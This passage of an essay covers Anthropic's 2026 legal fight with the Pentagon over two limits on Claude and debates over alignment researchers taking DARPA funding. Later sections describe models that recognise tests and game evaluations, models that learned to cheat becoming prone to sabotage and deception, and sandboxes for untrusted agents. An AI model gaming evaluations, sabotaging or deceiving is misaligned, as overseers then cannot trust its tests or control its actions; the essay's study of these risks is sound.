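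Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he thought the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object to lawful surveillance of foreigners. On weapons, he argued that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without a human, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He offered to work with the department to make them reliable, but said it had not accepted.

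His objection to surveillance was therefore a matter of principle, whereas his objection to autonomous weapons could disappear as the models improve.

### "All lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

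Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's research chief, spent the winter exchanging drafts. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

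On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

That last order affected much more than the contract. Having other funders makes it easier to refuse defense money, and Anthropic had many other customers. But many of those customers were also defense contractors, or feared offending the government. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about dealing with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

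Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the company wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also objected to Anthropic's statements to the press, and to an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object.

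The department's conduct makes it hard to know how much it believed in the danger. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed.

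In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2010 law at issue there concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She did not require the department to buy Claude.

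In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war. On September 25, the court ruled two to one for the department. The 2018 law in this case covers a risk from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

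Anthropic also pointed out that it can't interfere with a model once the department has it. The majority replied that the department will want newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one in training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

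The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The broader ban on dealing with Anthropic is not in effect, because the California ruling still stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not responded by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the government.

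By June the Pentagon was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to replace Anthropic's, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). By September it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

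### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the department's secure systems. OpenAI said the agreement had "red lines: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

Those are almost the same limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract over. Either the department accepted from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic, or OpenAI's limits bind the department less tightly. Amodei took the second view, calling the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was not a neutral judge of a rival, but Hegseth's January order supports his view, since it required every AI contract to allow any lawful use. That order would permit limits that only repeat what the law already forbids, but not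 Anthropic's.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the agreement because the company had announced it before defining limits on surveillance without judicial oversight and on weapons that kill without human authorization. She thought these limits "deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not object to working with the military, writing that "AI has an important role in national security", and said she planned to stay in the same field.

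Other employees took Anthropic's side without leaving their jobs. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly.

Outside the industry, the organized reaction also favored Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists at least 15 briefs supporting the company in April, from groups including retired judges, Catholic theologians, former service secretaries and technology trade associations. One brief supported the government. Many of the trade associations' members sell to the government and feared similar treatment, so the briefs are better evidence of contractors' worries than of public opinion.

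### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument is mainly about authority. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it had no intention of using Claude for the two forbidden purposes. On this view, the department was refusing to let a supplier decide, whatever its own plans were.

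The one brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. Joel Thayer, who wrote it, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he said in a statement from the institute that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The practical worry is that a commander who depends on a model in combat needs to know it will work, and an officer with seconds to act can't stop to call the company.

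Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a say over particular operations. It had told the department in advance which two jobs its product should not do, and had offered to help with the move to another supplier if those terms were unacceptable. It also argued that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. The company could want its terms in writing even if it trusted this government, because the next one would inherit the contract.

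The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed that the department could do so. The disagreement is over whether the argument also justified the designation. The appeals court's majority thought it did, because contractors who built Claude into their work for the department would bring back the same dependence, and examining each use would be slow and expensive. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only the government's mistrust of the company to justify the designation.

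Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The limits OpenAI describes may therefore last only until the department wants to cross them.

### Refusing a use while keeping the customer

| Who refused | What they refused | What they still offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Project Maven, and for many any work on war | Their work on civilian products | Google left the project |
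| Google, 2018–2025 | Weapons and some surveillance | Other military work | It dropped the pledge |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two uses of Claude | Intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations | It lost most of its defense work |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The same two uses, by its own account | Models for secure systems | It won the work |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, 2026 | Working for OpenAI | Robotics work elsewhere | She resigned |

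None of these companies refused to do business with the military. Only some of the Google staff came close to the position of Benjamin Kuipers, who takes no military money for any purpose.

Anthropic's refusal most resembles the psychologists' ban on a role, because it ruled out two uses and left the rest of the relationship alone. But the psychologists limited only their own work, while Anthropic tried to limit what a customer did with a finished product. The physicists who boycotted Reagan's missile shield didn't try to do that either, since they only declined to do the research and had no say over what the department did with other people's results. Under the agreement Anthropic wanted, the department would have had Claude on its own systems and promised not to use it in certain ways, which is why officials could describe a contract term as a veto.

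The objection to autonomous weapons resembles the one David Parnas made to the missile shield's software in 1985. Both came from people who were willing to work for the military but judged, on technical grounds, that nobody could trust the system to do the job. The objection to surveillance is more like Alexander Beilinson's proposal that mathematicians shun the National Security Agency, though Beilinson wanted to cut off the agency entirely.

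Anthropic's refusal, like the missile-shield boycott, doesn't seem to have left the department short of suppliers. But Parnas kept his other defense contracts, whereas in 2026 the government tried to cut Anthropic off from both the department and its contractors. Thousands of physicists at dozens of universities had signed the boycott, so no single university department stood out. Anthropic refused alone, and although some employees of OpenAI and Google backed it in court, their employers were competing to replace it.

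## Will alignment researchers take defense money?

Most of the AI company staff who protested military contracts worked on products. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. They had little reason to think about defense money until recently because hardly anyone offered them any, but DARPA made two offers in 2026.

### Who pays for alignment research now

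Nobody publishes a total for spending on alignment research. Much of the research happens inside companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which don't seem to report what they spend on it. Their gifts to outsiders are easier to trace and vary widely. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a British fund, while Microsoft gave New York University's Alignment Research Group an unrestricted $25,000, according to NYU (2026).

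The best-known foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed topics including hidden backdoors in models, ways to monitor a model's internal activity, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

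The British government runs the Alignment Project through its AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million, plus computing promised by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. New partners have since raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 of them. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

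American civilian agencies spend far more on AI, but it's unclear how much of that goes to alignment. The National Science Foundation spends over $700 million a year on AI research of all kinds, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, which uses that term because of a presidential order in September 2026. The foundation is also a partner in the larger of DARPA's two offers, so Americans seeking civilian money for alignment may now find some of it in a defense program.

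### AICRAFT

The first offer was a small pilot called AICRAFT, which DARPA paid for in the spring of 2026. AE Studio, a software consultancy that reinvests its profits in alignment research, ran the pilot. The company thought alignment researchers had more ideas than time to test them, so it planned to choose six and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. The engineers would work at least 60 hours, and the researcher would work about four and receive a $1,000 stipend. Applicants had until March 27 to send a 500-word abstract. AE Studio would then recommend the most promising projects to DARPA for another three months.

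AE Studio believed this was DARPA's first direct approach to alignment researchers. But the Air Force had already taken up alignment through its joint program with MIT, the DAF AI Accelerator, which lists a project on "Explainable AI and Transparent Value Alignment". The people who worked on that project may not have called themselves alignment researchers.

It is hard to find out what came of AICRAFT. AE Studio promised each researcher a final report, but it doesn't seem to have published the reports, the researchers' names or the number of applicants. It has since advertised what its employee Mike Vaiana calls a "new government-funded research program", again with six researchers, two-week sprints and a chance of longer funding. Some agency presumably thought the format was worth funding, but we can't tell from that whether the research was any good.

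The first round was open to any testable idea in AI control, alignment or interpretability, but applicants to the new one must address one of six questions that AE Studio has chosen. ARPA's computing office also moved from open-ended support to set goals, but that took most of a decade.

### AI Forge

DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge on June 1, 2026, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing AI models. It offers much more money than AICRAFT. In the first round, a university team could request up to $1.5 million for a year's work, plus computing, according to *About AI Forge*, the program website run by the contractor GovSignals.

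DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- Interpretability means making an AI system's behavior understandable to people. One challenge is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, so that an operator can predict what it will do under stress. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without being able to look inside the model.
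- Control means getting a system to carry out human intent and stopping it when it doesn't. DARPA wants models that notice their own uncertainty and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants sandboxes, closed environments built on the assumption that the AI agent inside can't be trusted, which would stop an agent from carrying secrets from one classification level to another.
- Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working under deliberate attack. An enemy might plant a few corrupted files in the training data, or take over some members of a group of cooperating agents.

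DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. But Open Philanthropy's 2025 list also includes backdoors and monitoring a model's internal activity, so a researcher could send nearly the same proposal to both funders.

Eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA's account of the workshop doesn't mention any university researchers. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles applications and contracts, and a Governing Council chooses the winners. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, of which only the National Science Foundation and the standards center are civilian.

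The results should be open, since DARPA calls the work fundamental research and expects teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. But only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before their team can pitch. British grants in the field drew applications from 42 countries, so these rules will keep out some people who would have taken the money.

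DARPA says nearly 130 universities responded to the first call. By late August the first round had closed, and the program's website listed 129 institutions and no active projects. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced any winners yet. It expects to hold a new round about every six months.

The 129 responses are weak evidence about alignment researchers because DARPA wanted one reply from each university, authorized by its head of research or someone equally senior. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, for example, gathered information from staff and prepared a single response, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list, but they may have missed the deadline, which was three weeks after the launch. New York University is on the list, but that doesn't show whether anyone in its alignment group would apply.

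### The argument on LessWrong

When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, a reader strongly opposed to war objected. The reader argued that armies are about the worst misusers of AI because they want it to be dangerous, and that the only point of aligning a military AI is to make it as dangerous as possible without losing control of it. The reader compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference.

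The reader also argued that aligning a model with an army doesn't make it safe, because the model then does what the army wants. AI also needs firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and to obeying the law. American military action in Iran and Venezuela, which the reader considered illegal, made the advertisement worse.

Vaiana answered respectfully. He said he had once refused to take part in a neuroscience experiment at Princeton because he couldn't be sure that a fly with an electrode in its brain wasn't suffering. But he pointed out that AICRAFT was basic research (6.1), which he called "the same category as NSF grants". He thought someone who shared the reader's values would therefore have no reason to stop it unless they wanted to stop all basic research on alignment.

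Another supporter argued more bluntly that if alignment researchers refuse its money, the Defense Department will still build AI, with help from fewer and worse people. Researchers who refused in order to avoid complicity would then have brought about the result they feared. The supporter added that the department has the budget to solve alignment and a strong reason to do so, since it can't use a system that hides its objectives. This supporter considers giving AI good values a wish rather than a technical proposal, and would judge the research only by whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

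Other readers asked who would judge the proposals, who would own the data and code, and what the officials in charge thought the alignment problem was. Vaiana said that AE Studio would judge the proposals and that it was reluctant to be too specific about what it wanted, since it hoped for many kinds of ideas.

### How well the arguments hold up

Vaiana's point about basic research is partly right, because researchers can probably publish their results. But 6.1 money, unlike most of the National Science Foundation's, is meant to serve national security, and AE Studio itself had linked AICRAFT to DARPA's goal of "military-grade" AI. An alignment researcher who rejects the money can still do the same research for another funder, like Benjamin Kuipers.

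The argument that the military will build AI anyway is stronger, and the department's conduct supports it. When Anthropic refused two uses of its model, the department moved to other suppliers within months. The department wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

But that sentence undermines the other half of the supporters' case. They say the department will deploy AI whether or not it is aligned, but also that it needs alignment because it can't deploy AI without it. These claims can both be true only if they are about different systems. If officials will accept a poorly aligned system, they have less reason to pay for a solution. If they won't, refusing to help might delay the system, which is what the objector wants.

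The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some reason to expect delay. It argues that weak models limited the military's use of AI until recently, and that a lack of trust will increasingly limit it. Commanders would gain a lot by giving a good model more data, more authority and access to the open internet, but only if they were confident in its alignment. Alignment research could therefore lead the military to let AI make decisions that people now make. A few two-week sprints won't do that, but a large, successful program might.

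The objector's argument about misuse has a different weakness, which is that an army can read alignment research that someone else paid for. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a language model, which a developer can switch on or off depending on how far it trusts the user. The method could keep knowledge of weapons from the public while giving authorized soldiers access to it. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with researchers at Anthropic, advertises that a Defense Department marketplace has approved it for purchase.

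Refusing defense money would therefore mainly affect which methods people work on next, and that depends more on the details of the funder's program than on whether it is called a defense program.

### Are military reliability and alignment the same problem?

Armies have long worried about the reliability of their machines. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Engineers could find a fault like that by working through the program's rules, but nobody can do the same with a neural network, whose behavior comes from up to trillions of numbers set in training.

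CNAS argues that misalignment is a "separate but related" problem. Its clearest example is an AI agent trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the course. It could still navigate the course, so making it more skillful would not have fixed the problem.

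CNAS uses cases like this to distinguish misaligned systems from unreliable ones in three ways. Greater capability usually improves an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one do more damage. A misaligned system can pass every test because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior under test conditions. Its errors also tend to add up because they all push toward the same wrong goal.

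The second of these is a problem for an army, which normally tests equipment to decide whether to trust it. AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80 percent of some alignment evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. So even a military that cares only about reliability has a reason to pay for alignment research, because without it the military can't trust its test results.

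DARPA seems to understand this. Its guide for AI Forge discusses agents whose learned goals diverge from their operators' and models that "game" an evaluation when they detect that they are being tested. So at least on paper, the military means more by alignment than ordinary reliability, contrary to what some suspect.

The objector's second argument is stronger. Companies try to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military and intelligence work calls for secrecy, for deceiving an enemy and sometimes for force. CNAS concludes that a model used for this work must be able to do these things when authorized without also doing them in other situations, which is harder than the civilian problem. There is reason to worry that the behavior would spread, because in experiments CNAS describes, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also became more inclined to sabotage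 and deception elsewhere. CNAS notes that there has been little research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It wants federal agencies, including DARPA, to fund basic alignment research that companies neglect. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, paid for the report that makes this case for government money.

All 15 of DARPA's challenges treat what the operator wants as the standard, and none covers what a model should do if the operator orders a crime. One challenge concerns models that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. Whether the operational benefits of such models outweigh the risks is disputed, but the guide "takes the position" that they do. A team could win money to make these models safer but would have trouble winning any to show that the military shouldn't use them.

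Whether alignment researchers find defense money acceptable depends on what they fear most. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control has good reason to help even an army they dislike control its models, because a military system that escaped its operators could harm everybody. But that success could look like a disaster to a researcher who mainly fears what governments will do with obedient AI. The two sides on LessWrong mostly disagreed about which danger to fear more, and better information about AICRAFT wouldn't have settled that.

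### What the five explanations predict

There is no good evidence yet on how alignment researchers as a group will respond. One person's objection on a forum and six places in a pilot are too little to show either a boycott or acceptance. The best evidence would compare people who could have applied to AI Forge with those who did. The Alignment Project has a list of more than 800 applicants, and a survey could ask the Americans among them whether they considered AI Forge and why they did or didn't apply.

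If equipment costs matter most, researchers who need large models and a lot of computing are likely to take the money, and economists and theorists are likely to stay away. AI Forge is designed to appeal to the first group. Computing doesn't count toward a project's $1.5 million limit and has no fixed ceiling. Equipment costs may also matter more as AI takes over the work. In a study by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known alignment failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A researcher who can use agents like these needs AICRAFT's engineers less and DARPA's computing more. The amount of computing that AI Forge applicants request would help show whether cost drives their decisions, especially if the largest requests came from universities without a company partner.

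The number of civilian funders makes refusal more likely, since few young fields have had so many. But these funders reject most applicants, and AICRAFT was aimed at people whose ideas had no other outlet. If access to other funding explains researchers' choices, defense money should attract mainly those whom the Alignment Project or Coefficient Giving has turned down, and many more if either funder withdraws. Some civilian funders also have military ties. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all paid for alignment research and sold to the Defense Department. A researcher who refuses a DARPA grant but accepts one from OpenAI has avoided defense money as usually defined, but perhaps not the military ties they objected to.

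Professional identity is harder to judge because the field is so new. Alignment researchers have no professional society that could adopt a code or ban a role. Many of them share the purpose of preventing a catastrophe, and the supporter on LessWrong appealed to it directly. That purpose doesn't forbid working for an army the way an anthropologist's duty to villagers might, but it could forbid particular tasks, such as helping a weapon choose targets without human involvement. If identity matters, we should expect researchers to accept a grant for interpretability and refuse one for autonomous weapons from the same agency, and to draw the line in much the same place in Britain and the United States. If they refused everything from DARPA, including research they would gladly do for a foundation, that would count against this explanation.

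Alignment research has had no defense scandal so far. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a company's contract, and no researcher had misled or hurt anyone. If scandals produce resistance, the field should be fairly relaxed about defense money, with complaints from individuals but no rules. That fits what has happened, but the field could also have few objections because it has had few offers. A scandal would test the explanation. For example, investigators might find that a method from an openly published alignment project had helped a weapon kill civilians, or that an agency had suppressed a finding that one of its systems was misaligned. The explanation would gain support if the field then adopted rules covering only the kind of work involved, and lose support if rules appeared without a scandal.

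The remaining explanation is politics. The objector on LessWrong brought up Iran and Venezuela, so opinions of the current administration clearly affect some people. AE Studio's argument that a nation with aligned AI "gets AI it can trust with the mission" probably appeals to some readers and puts off others for the same reason. Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about defense money, and the 2020 survey of AI professionals is too small and too old to substitute for one. If politics is decisive, American applications for defense grants should rise or fall when the president changes, even if the grants and the research problems stay the same. The change should have little effect on British researchers whose own defense ministry offers similar terms.
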